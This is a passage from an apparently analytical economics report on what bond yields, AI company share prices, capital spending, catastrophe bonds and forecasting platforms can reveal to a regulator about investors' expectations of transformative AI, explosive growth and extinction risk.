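Björkegren raises the possibility that investors care whether a lab publishes its weights because this affects investment. Big technology companies can pay for much of their own AI spending, but an open model gives all kinds of firms a reason to build their own systems, perhaps with borrowed money. Investors may also have different expectations about who will gain. If closed models enrich a few companies while open ones spread the benefits, bondholders might expect to share in the gains only from open models. That would fit Maresca's 2026 economic model, in which yields fall because the people who buy bonds don't own the AI.

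Open and closed models were sometimes released within days of each other, which is a reason for caution about the results. OpenAI released o1, a closed model, on December 5, 2024, and Meta released Llama 3.3, an open one, the next day. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open model two days before the closed GPT-5. Yields can't have both fallen and risen over nearly the same month. The regression separates the two effects by using other dates and assuming that the effects add up, but few releases of one kind came without a release of the other kind close by.

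If the pattern is real, it resolves much of the puzzle about 2022. Across all 47 releases, the change in yields is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Investors would then not have needed a high expectation of extinction or abundance in 2022, because the open releases would have reversed most of the fall in that expectation caused by the closed ones.

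## Do share prices say more than interest rates?

Carl Shulman observed in 2023 that people who expect a lot from AI mostly buy shares in AI companies and rarely bet on bonds. Share prices therefore seem a more natural place to look for their forecasts, but they are harder to interpret than bond yields because they depend on interest rates as well as on the earnings investors expect.

### Profits divided by a discount rate

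A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits. In an appendix to their 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use the simplest formula for its price. In slightly different notation, it is

P = D / k

where D is the yearly profit and k is the discount rate, which is the real interest rate plus compensation for risk. If profits grow at a rate g forever, the formula becomes P = D / (k − g).

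At a discount rate of 5%, a company that earns $5 a year forever is worth $100. Suppose AI doubles its profit to $10. If the discount rate rises to 8%, the company is worth $125, but if the rate rises to 15%, it is worth only $67.

γ determines which effect is stronger. Suppose AI makes everyone three times as rich by some date, and the company's profits triple too. The payment on that date is three times as large, but each dollar is worth 3^(−γ) times as much to the people who receive it. The payment's value today therefore rises by 73% if γ is 0.5, stays the same if γ is 1, and falls by two thirds if γ is 2.

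So faster growth lowers average share prices when γ is above 1. Chow and colleagues state this condition backwards, but their example fits it. They cite an estimate from mortgage borrowing that implies a γ of 10, and say that share prices would then fall strongly. Macroeconomists often put γ above 1, while asset-pricing researchers who measure risk aversion separately usually put it below 1. Economists who disagree about γ could therefore take the same rise in the stock market as evidence for opposite forecasts.

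At γ = 1, the value used in the essay, the average share price would not react to growth. Wachter and Wachter's model has this property. In it, a claim on all of the economy's future consumption costs 49.5 times one year's consumption, whether or not investors expect AI booms.

### Extinction, seizure and private companies

Chow and colleagues called it futile to infer AI timelines from share prices, and the ambiguous effect of growth is one of their four reasons. They give the most weight to extinction. Fear of it lowers share prices, so it could cancel out the effect of hopes for a boom.

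Shareholders might also never receive the profits from a boom. By 2023 OpenAI had promised to cap its investors' returns, and Chow and colleagues thought other labs might sign a "windfall clause", a promise to donate profits above some threshold. A government might nationalize a company that had built transformative AI.

Their remaining reason was that some leading labs were private. No stock index would include OpenAI, even if investors expected it to build transformative AI within a year. One commenter replied that part of OpenAI's value should still be reflected in Microsoft's share price, because Microsoft was about to invest $10 billion for payments rumoured to total up to $105 billion. The commenter first calculated that this should add 60% to Microsoft's value, but another reader pointed out that the calculation treated the total as yearly revenue. Spread over ten years, the payments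 would justify a rise of about 6%. The shares rose by about 1% when Microsoft confirmed the deal, though investors had probably expected it.

This objection is now largely out of date. SpaceX, which plans to launch AI data centres into orbit, went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI filed for a listing that month (PitchBook, 2026). On November 19, Anthropic became the first major AI lab to list its shares. It sold them at $83 and they closed at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

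Some readers thought that "futile" went too far even in 2023. One suggested comparing chip makers with the rest of the stock market, since a higher discount rate lowers both. He noted that Nvidia's shares had gained about 161% in less than a year, almost exactly the essay's hoped-for return from a leveraged bet against bonds. The comparison removes much of the discount rate's effect but not all of it, because a rise in rates lowers share prices more for companies whose profits lie further in the future.

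A forecast based on share prices still needs a baseline. A commenter on another copy of Chow and colleagues' appendix pointed out that Nvidia was worth $400 billion, but that nobody could observe what it would be worth without the prospect of an AI boom. By August 2026 it was worth more than $5 trillion, according to Fortune (2026), and had earned $120.1 billion in its last fiscal year, so investors were paying a little over 40 times its yearly profit. Profits must grow further to justify that price, but much of the rise in Nvidia's value since 2023 reflects profits it has already made.

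AI shares can also cost more than their expected profits justify. One commenter on the appendix argued that donors should be willing to overpay for them, because donors' money would do the most good in futures where AI arrives soon. Households that fear losing out to AI have a similar reason to buy the shares, as in Chen's model.

Land and raw materials have most of the same problems. If AI can replace workers but not land or copper, land and copper could become enormously valuable in a boom. But Chow and colleagues stress that this depends on an uncertain assumption about how the future economy will make things. Higher interest rates would also lower the present value of future rents, and extinction would end those rents.

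### What does Anthropic's price imply?

*The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) calculates the profits a company would need to justify its share price. It assumes that shareholders earn 10% a year until 2031, and that the company is then worth 21.3 times its yearly profit, the current ratio for large American technology companies.

On these assumptions, a company worth $1.75 trillion in November 2026 has to be worth $2.8 trillion five years later and earn about $132 billion a year. That is slightly more than Nvidia's latest annual profit. If the company keeps 23.7 cents of each dollar of sales, as Bernstein and Cummings assume, it needs yearly revenue of about $560 billion, roughly 12 times Anthropic's pace in the second quarter of 2026. (Their published figure, for a valuation of $2 trillion, is $519 billion, but the assumptions they list give nearly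 $640 billion.)

Other analysts look further ahead. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion before the listing. He expected its revenue to approach $1 trillion a year by 2036, with a worst case of $200 billion and a best case of $1.5 trillion, according to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). The research firm New Constructs calculated that a price of $2 trillion would require profits twice as large as Nvidia's by 2035, and thought Anthropic might be worth only $144 billion, according to Dina's *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (2026).

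A profit of $132 billion is extraordinary for one company, but it is only about 0.1% of the roughly $120 trillion that the world economy produces each year (Fortune, 2026). Much of Anthropic's revenue could also come from business that other software companies lose, or from wages that its customers stop paying. Investors can therefore justify the price without expecting world growth to speed up much.

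Damodaran's forecast would look oddly low in an explosive boom. If world output grew 30% a year, it would reach about $1,650 trillion after ten years, and revenue of $1 trillion would be only 0.06% of it. Someone who expected that boom would probably expect a leading AI lab to get a larger share.

But the price alone doesn't rule out a boom. At γ = 1, the discount rate rises one for one with growth, so the gap between them, k − g, stays the same. If that gap is five percentage points, a company that always earns 0.07% of world output is worth about $1.75 trillion today, whether output grows at 2% a year or 30%. In this simple case, the price depends on the company's expected share of the economy but not on how fast the economy is expected to grow.

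The finance professor Ludovic Phalippou doubts that such calculations can find a company's true value. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), he jokes that the difference between a valuation of $1 trillion and one of $1.5 trillion probably depends on whether the analyst assumes permanent growth of 3% or 3.5%. The joke exaggerates, since with a discount rate of 10% that change would add only about 8% to the valuation. Still, Damodaran's best case for revenue is more than seven times his worst, which supports Phalippou's complaint that the inputs matter more than the mathematics.

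### Working backwards from capital spending

Companies also reveal their expectations through what they build. Wachter and Wachter assume that the five big technology companies they study expect to at least break even on their AI investment, and calculate how much more productive AI capital must have become to make that possible.

The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. Servers and chips last about four years, so Wachter and Wachter assume that this spending just replaced the quarter of the companies' capital that wore out that year, which implies that they had $620 billion of capital in total. In their model, if productivity is multiplied by X, the companies want X times as much capital.

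Suppose they build the extra capital in the first year and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three. Their spending over the four years is

620 × (0.25 + X − 1 + 0.75X)

billion dollars. Actual and projected spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, which gives an X of about 2.7.

Three quarters of that spending was still a forecast when they wrote, and no company had given official guidance for 2027. Even if spending in 2027 only matched the forecast for 2026, X would still be about 2.4.

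A jump of this size adds only about 5% to GDP by 2030, because AI starts at roughly 3% of the economy. Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more jumps of the same size, each with a 50% chance.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | GDP added by AI | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ("moderate") | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One ("transformative") | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two ("singularity") | 25% | 58% | 39% |

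Even Wachter and Wachter's "singularity" adds only about 7% a year to growth over seven years. Growth of 30% a year would multiply output more than sixfold in that time. The probabilities in the table don't come from investment data. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty about whether a jump will occur.

Wachter and Wachter derive their long-run growth forecast from share prices. In May 2026, the dividends of the S&P 500 companies were about 1.06% of their share prices. In the growth formula, this yield equals the return investors require (k) minus the expected growth rate of dividends (g). To estimate k, Wachter and Wachter add an assumed risk premium of 5% to a 30-year real interest rate of 2.7% and round the result to 8%. They then subtract the yield and conclude that investors expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. In their model, this growth rate corresponds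 to a 4% yearly chance of another AI jump after 2030.

The calculation's weak point is the risk premium, which nobody can observe. If investors demand a premium of only 3%, the implied growth is about 4.6%. Companies also buy back shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total dividends. If buybacks retire 2% of shares a year and dividends per share grow 7%, total dividends grow only about 5%.

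The forecast is very uncertain. In the moderate case, AI adds an average of 30% to GDP by 2050, but the middle 80% of simulations range from 5% to 58%. About 44% of simulations contain no further jump after 2030.

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending may also be a mistake, because managers could be caught up in a bubble or each company could be building as if it would win the whole market. They test the second possibility by repeating the calculation for each company alone. The required productivity gains then range from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, so competition alone doesn't explain the result, though collective overoptimism still could.

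### Why dangerous companies can have expensive shares

A shareholder profits only in futures where people survive and the law still protects her property. A high price for AI shares therefore doesn't mean that investors think AI is safe. They might expect a good chance of moderate profits, or a small chance of enormous ones.

The table shows how much a company would have to be worth in those futures, after the usual discounting, to justify a price of $1.75 trillion today.

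| Chance that people survive and shareholders keep their property | Value of the company in those futures |
|---|---|
| 90% | $1.9 trillion |
| 50% | $3.5 trillion |
| 10% | $17.5 trillion |

The price can even rise when the danger grows. Suppose investors learn that AI is more powerful than they thought. They lower their estimate of the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 25%, but triple their estimate of the company's value in that outcome, from $3.5 trillion to $10.5 trillion. The company's price rises from $1.75 trillion to about $2.6 trillion.

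Comparing AI shares with bonds doesn't solve this problem, since extinction would make both worthless. But if a government seized AI companies and kept paying its debts, their shares would become worthless while its bonds held their value. Low AI share prices could therefore reflect fear of nationalization, even among investors with great faith in the technology.

Capital spending is also a poor measure of extinction risk, because servers wear out quickly. In Wachter and Wachter's model, AI capital has to earn 40% a year, of which 15% goes to investors and 25% replaces worn-out equipment. Adding a 1% yearly risk of extinction raises the required return to about 41% and reduces the optimal amount of capital by only about 4%. A 10% yearly risk would reduce it by about a third. Managers who believed in both the 10% risk and a 2.7-fold jump in productivity would still want over 75% more AI capital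 than before.

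## What can a risk assessor read from market prices?

A regulator deciding whether an AI company may release a new model would like to know how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Experts disagree enormously, so an estimate based on the decisions of people with trillions of dollars at stake would help. The 30-year real yield looks promising because the Treasury publishes it every business day and, in theory, it rises with the chance of extinction.

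The calculations in this section are original to this report and use the shortcut formula −ln(1 − q)/T, where q is the chance of extinction before a T-year bond matures.

| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3 basis points |
| 10% | 35 basis points |
| 50% | 231 basis points |

A 1% chance that everyone dies within 30 years would alarm most regulators, but it adds only three basis points to the yield. To keep the risk below one in 10,000 a year, a regulator would have to detect a change of a single basis point.

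### The size of ordinary movements

Yields often move further than that for reasons unrelated to extinction. On August 19, 2026, the US Treasury said it would double its buybacks of long-term bonds, and Tipswatch reports that 30-year real yields briefly fell by about nine basis points. According to Morningstar, the ordinary 30-year yield fell by 18.5 basis points in the six trading days to November 23. It had risen by 103 basis points between its February low and its October high.

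Borrowing by AI companies also moves yields. Economists at AMRO, which monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, studied 14 bond issues by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle between January 2023 and October 2026. The 10-year real yield rose by about 3.1 basis points more on announcement days than on other days, according to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026).

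The table converts these movements into the chance of extinction that would have the same effect.

| Movement | Size | Equivalent chance of extinction before the bond matures |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of one AI company's bond issue (10-year real yield) | 3.1 basis points | 0.3% |
| Treasury buyback announcement (30-year real yield) | 9 basis points | 3% |
| Six trading days in November 2026 (ordinary 30-year yield) | 18.5 basis points | 5% |
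| February to October 2026 (ordinary 30-year yield) | 103 basis points | 27% |

A regulator could average yields over several months to remove the daily noise, but the slower influences are larger still.

### Ageing, debt and central banks

*The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand* (Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues, 2025) treats the long-run interest rate as the price that balances the supply of assets (government debt, private capital and the value of future profits) with the amount that households and foreigners want to own. Since 1950, the demand for US assets at a given interest rate has grown by 415% of a year's GDP and the supply by only 31%. Demand grew partly because the population aged and older people own more assets. Inequality, foreign buyers and slower productivity growth also contributed. The average real return on US assets, most of them private, has fallen by about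 two percentage points since the 1950s. A 50% chance of extinction within 30 years would raise returns by slightly more than that.

Their projections show how hard it is to know what the yield would be without AI. Ageing should add another 200% of GDP to asset demand by 2100, which by itself would lower rates. But it should also raise the cost of Social Security and Medicare from 11% of GDP to nearly 20%. If Congress borrows the difference, the extra debt passes 100% of GDP by 2060 and approaches 500% by 2100, and rates eventually rise. In the main version of the model, government debt could reach 250% of GDP without raising rates. That result disappears if, as the debt grows, investors stop accepting a lower return on government bonds. The baseline for a 30-year yield therefore depends partly on what investors expect Congress to do about pensions.

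The Ramsey rule omits all of this, unlike the model in Auclert and colleagues. In their model, higher business profits also increase the supply of assets, so an AI boom in profits could raise yields even if no investor expected 30% growth or extinction.

Long bonds also pay a *term premium*, the extra return investors demand because the price of a long bond can fall a lot before it matures. AMRO's economists estimate that this premium rises by about 2.5 basis points on the days when AI companies announce bond issues. In the first three quarters of 2026, the five companies issued about $160 billion of dollar debt with an average maturity of 16.5 years. That is a fifth of what the Treasury raised from 10-, 20- and 30-year securities, and investors have to be willing to hold it. In late September the ordinary 30-year yield passed 5.61%, a level last seen in 2002. A strategist quoted in The Straits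 Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026) had been waiting more than a month for big buyers looking for cheap bonds.

Specialists disagree about how much of the recent rise in yields comes from AI borrowing. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, Brooks (2026) blames the budget deficit. He argues that corporate borrowing is far below its level in the technology bubble of the early 2000s, while government borrowing is large by historical standards. In November, in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), he proposed using a drop in AI shares, caused by fears of stricter rules for data centres, as a test. He reasoned that if AI borrowing had been pushing yields up, yields should have fallen along with the shares, but they barely moved.

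One week is a weak test, though. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear than the AI fallout* (2026) reports that yields did fall sharply in October as AI shares sold off and investors rushed into Treasuries. Yields then rose in November because investors worried that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates to slow inflation. Christensen and Rudebusch, whose data end in 2025, could attribute only about a fifth of the earlier rise in r-star to news about deficits. If specialists can't agree whether deficits or data centres caused a rise of a full percentage point, a regulator is unlikely to be able to isolate the 35 basis points that a 10% chance of extinction would add.

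### Twenty-nine percent or nothing

The regulator could instead assume that AI explains the whole difference between today's yield and some baseline. Halperin gave the 30-year real yield as 2.75% in his Mercatus Center interview of March 31, 2026, up from 1.6% at the end of 2022. If AI explained all of that rise, the chance of transformative AI within 30 years would be

q = 1 − e^(−30 × 0.0115)

or about 29%. But Chow and colleagues calculated in 2023 that the yield would be 2.8% in a world without transformative AI. Measured from there, the March yield implies no chance at all.

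| Yield assumed without transformative AI | Where the assumption comes from | Implied chance within 30 years, March 2026 (2.75%) | Implied chance within 30 years, August 2026 (2.97%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.44% | Lowest monthly average, November 2021 | 62% | 64% |
| 0.7% | Average for 2022 | 46% | 49% |
| 1.6% | Last day of 2022 | 29% | 34% |
| 2.8% | The 2023 model | None | 5% |
| 3.8% | The same model with time preference at 2% | None | None |

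The choice of baseline largely determines the answer. The 2023 model was 1.2 percentage points too high at the end of 2022, and by the shortcut that error is as large as the effect of a 30% chance of extinction. Using an actual past yield avoids this problem, but then the regulator has to assume that investors saw no chance of transformative AI at the time. If they already saw a 10% chance at the end of 2022, the 29% becomes 36%. Using FRED's average of 2.62% for March 2026 instead of a single day's yield would lower the 29% to 26%.

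### What a perfect market would leave out

The yield would be the wrong number for the regulator's purposes even if every investor were well informed and she knew the baseline exactly.

An AI regulator would want to prevent extinction and might want to speed up abundance, but the prospect of either raises the yield in the same way. The yield would also reflect the risk of extinction from nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an asteroid, which she has no power over.

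She also could not work out how much of the risk comes from the company she is assessing, since there is only one 30-year real yield for all companies. She might look for a change in the yield when that company releases a model. Suppose a release adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction within 30 years, and ordinary news typically moves the yield by five basis points a day. Over 30 trading days, ordinary news would move the yield by about 27 basis points, while the release would move it by about three. She would need roughly 260 such releases to distinguish the effect from chance, and Andrews and Farboodi had 30, from four companies.

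Prices also combine probabilities with attitudes to risk. A world might face a 10% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of a disaster that halves everyone's consumption, and an 80% chance that nothing changes. If risk aversion is γ = 1, a unit of consumption is worth twice as much after the disaster, so a safe bond is worth 0.8 + 0.1 × 2 = 1, the same as if there were no danger. If γ = 3, the unit is worth eight times as much after the disaster and the bond is worth 0.8 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.6. Its 30-year yield would then be more than one and a half percentage points lower than in a safe world, and a regulator would be badly mistaken to take that as reassurance.

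Using the yield as a trigger for regulation would also make it a less reliable measure of risk. Suppose a government promised to halt AI development whenever the implied chance of extinction passed 10%. Investors who trusted the promise would expect the halt to save them, so the yield might never reach the trigger level. A low yield could then mean either that investors think AI is safe or that they expect the regulator to step in, even though the regulator is waiting for the yield to rise. The Treasury could also lower long-term yields by buying back its bonds, and AI companies could raise them by issuing bonds.

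### A ceiling and a record

A yield is more useful as a rough upper limit on the chance investors give to transformative AI. In March 2022 the 10-year real yield was below −1%. Suppose it would be −1% today if nobody expected transformative AI. The actual yield of 2.91% on December 2, 2026, reported by EconoTimes, would then imply a 32% chance of transformative AI within ten years. For investors to put the chance at 50%, the yield without any expectation of transformative AI would have to be about −4%.

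That is decent evidence against a widespread, confident belief in very short timelines, at least among the savers whose decisions set the rate. The evidence was stronger at the end of 2022, when the same calculation gave an upper limit of 23% and Chow and colleagues wrote that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of up to ten years. A fear of survivable disasters could make either limit too low. The yield also does not rule out a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years, which a regulator might reasonably act on.

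Changes in yields over a few weeks avoid much of the trouble with baselines, because demographics and Medicare policy usually change little in that time. Event studies like the one by Andrews and Farboodi therefore give a regulator a public record of how investors with a lot of money at stake reacted to model releases. But these reactions are hard to interpret, since economists can't yet explain why yields have mostly fallen around releases of closed models.

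A risk assessor could still use market prices to decide when to ask questions. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years would add about 105 basis points to the 10-year real yield. If that yield jumped by a percentage point after an AI announcement, and no change in inflation, deficits or central bank policy explained it, she would have good reason to ask bond traders why.

### Bonds that pay more when the economy grows

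Chow and colleagues asked in 2023 for new instruments that would measure expected growth directly: GDP-linked bonds, GDP swaps and prediction markets on GDP. Payments on a GDP-linked bond would rise with output, as payments on an inflation-linked bond rise with prices. In a GDP swap, one side would pay a fixed growth rate and the other the actual growth rate, so the fixed rate would serve as a forecast.

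People can settle these contracts after a boom but not after extinction, so neither the swap's fixed rate nor the price ratio of a GDP-linked bond to an ordinary real bond reflects extinction risk.

Even a growth forecast taken from bond prices could differ widely from expected growth. If there is a 10% chance that output rises tenfold within ten years and a 90% chance that it doesn't change, expected output in ten years is 1.9 times today's, which is growth of 6.6% a year. If γ is 1 and everyone shares the boom equally, the GDP-linked bond costs 1.00 and the ordinary bond 0.91, ignoring impatience. A regulator who took the ratio of those prices as a forecast would get growth of about 1% a year. If the boom instead halves bondholders' consumption, the GDP-linked bond insures them against that loss, so they will pay more for it, and the same method gives about 10%.

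The price of the GDP-linked bond on its own may be more informative. If everyone shares the boom, the bond pays ten times as much but each unit is worth a tenth as much, so its price is 1.00 however likely the boom is. The chance of extinction would still lower that price. Investors' expectations of extinction could therefore be separated from their expectations of a boom by using both bonds, which isn't possible with an ordinary bond alone. The separation is clean only if γ is 1 and the gains are shared, and even then the price would still combine extinction with impatience and the risk of default.

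Buyers would also have to trust the government's growth figures for decades. Commenters on Tipswatch already worry that officials will tamper with the inflation index used to adjust TIPS, and GDP is harder to measure than consumer prices.

Land is an existing alternative with a much longer horizon. Chow and colleagues mention research that infers discount rates from rental contracts of up to 1,000 years and finds that they are surprisingly low, certainly below 10% a year. That rules out only extreme fears, because a rate just below 10% could still include a 9% annual risk of extinction, which would mean a 61% chance of extinction within a decade. Rental contracts are also hard to short, so pessimists have little influence on the price.

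### Disasters that people survive

A contract could pay out on a warning event, such as a cyberattack by an AI system that causes $100 billion of damage. The winners would be alive to collect, and courts would probably still be able to enforce the contract.

Contract prices would be close to traders' real forecasts for small disasters, but much less accurate for large ones, which are more like extinction. If traders see a 10% chance of an event that lowers consumption by 5%, then with γ = 3 the contract's price, divided by that of a safe bond, implies a chance of about 11%. If the event would halve consumption, the same 10% forecast would imply a chance of 47%.

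The regulator would have to work out for herself how the chance of a major AI accident relates to the chance of extinction. Suppose she learns that such an accident has a 20% chance of happening. If 1% of these accidents lead to extinction, that adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and if 30% do, it adds 6. An accident might even lower the risk by frightening governments into action. Her estimate would also leave out Yudkowsky's main fear, an AI that kills everyone without causing a smaller disaster first.

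*Catastrophe bonds*, which insurers use to cover hurricanes and earthquakes, have an advantage over other contracts on disasters because the payer can't default, even in a crisis. Investors hand over the money at the start. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer keeps it, and if not, the investors get it back with extra interest. For an AI disaster with a 2% yearly chance, the extra interest would be about two percentage points plus compensation for risk. It would include nothing for extinction, because investors would then lose the use of money held in Treasuries too.

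Unlike the other instruments, insurance could put a price on a single developer's risk. If the law required AI companies to carry liability insurance, each insurer would have to study its customer and set a premium. But the premium reflects losses only up to the policy's limit. With a limit of $1 billion and a 1% yearly chance of a disaster at least that large, the expected payout is $10 million a year, whether the disaster would cost $1 billion or $1 trillion. Raising the limit helps only up to the amount insurers can afford to pay, and the losses from human extinction would far exceed that amount.

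### Forecasts without money

A regulator can use a forecasting platform such as Metaculus to ask about the specific risk it cares about. A question can separate extinction from abundance and AI from nuclear war, and can even be limited to one company's model. Forecasters aren't betting dollars, so their answers don't depend on what a dollar will be worth after a disaster.

The weakness of Metaculus and play-money sites is that someone who thinks a forecast is wrong can improve her score by correcting it, but can't get rich. The usual argument for market efficiency doesn't apply there, so Chow and colleagues exclude these platforms from their list of instruments.

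Even a forecasting platform's scoring rule gives the wrong incentive on extinction questions. Suppose the platform penalizes each forecast by the square of its error. A forecaster who gives extinction a probability of p loses p² points if humanity survives. If humanity goes extinct, nobody is left to deduct points. Her best answer is therefore zero, whatever she believes. Forecasters who answer honestly do so to be helpful or to be seen as thoughtful, not because of the scoring.

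Questions about warning events don't have this flaw, since the platform can score them within a few years. A regulator could use the scores to find out who forecasts AI accidents well, then give those people's views on extinction more weight. This assumes that people who are good at predicting accidents or cyberattacks would also be good at predicting human extinction, which the scores can't confirm because extinction has never happened.
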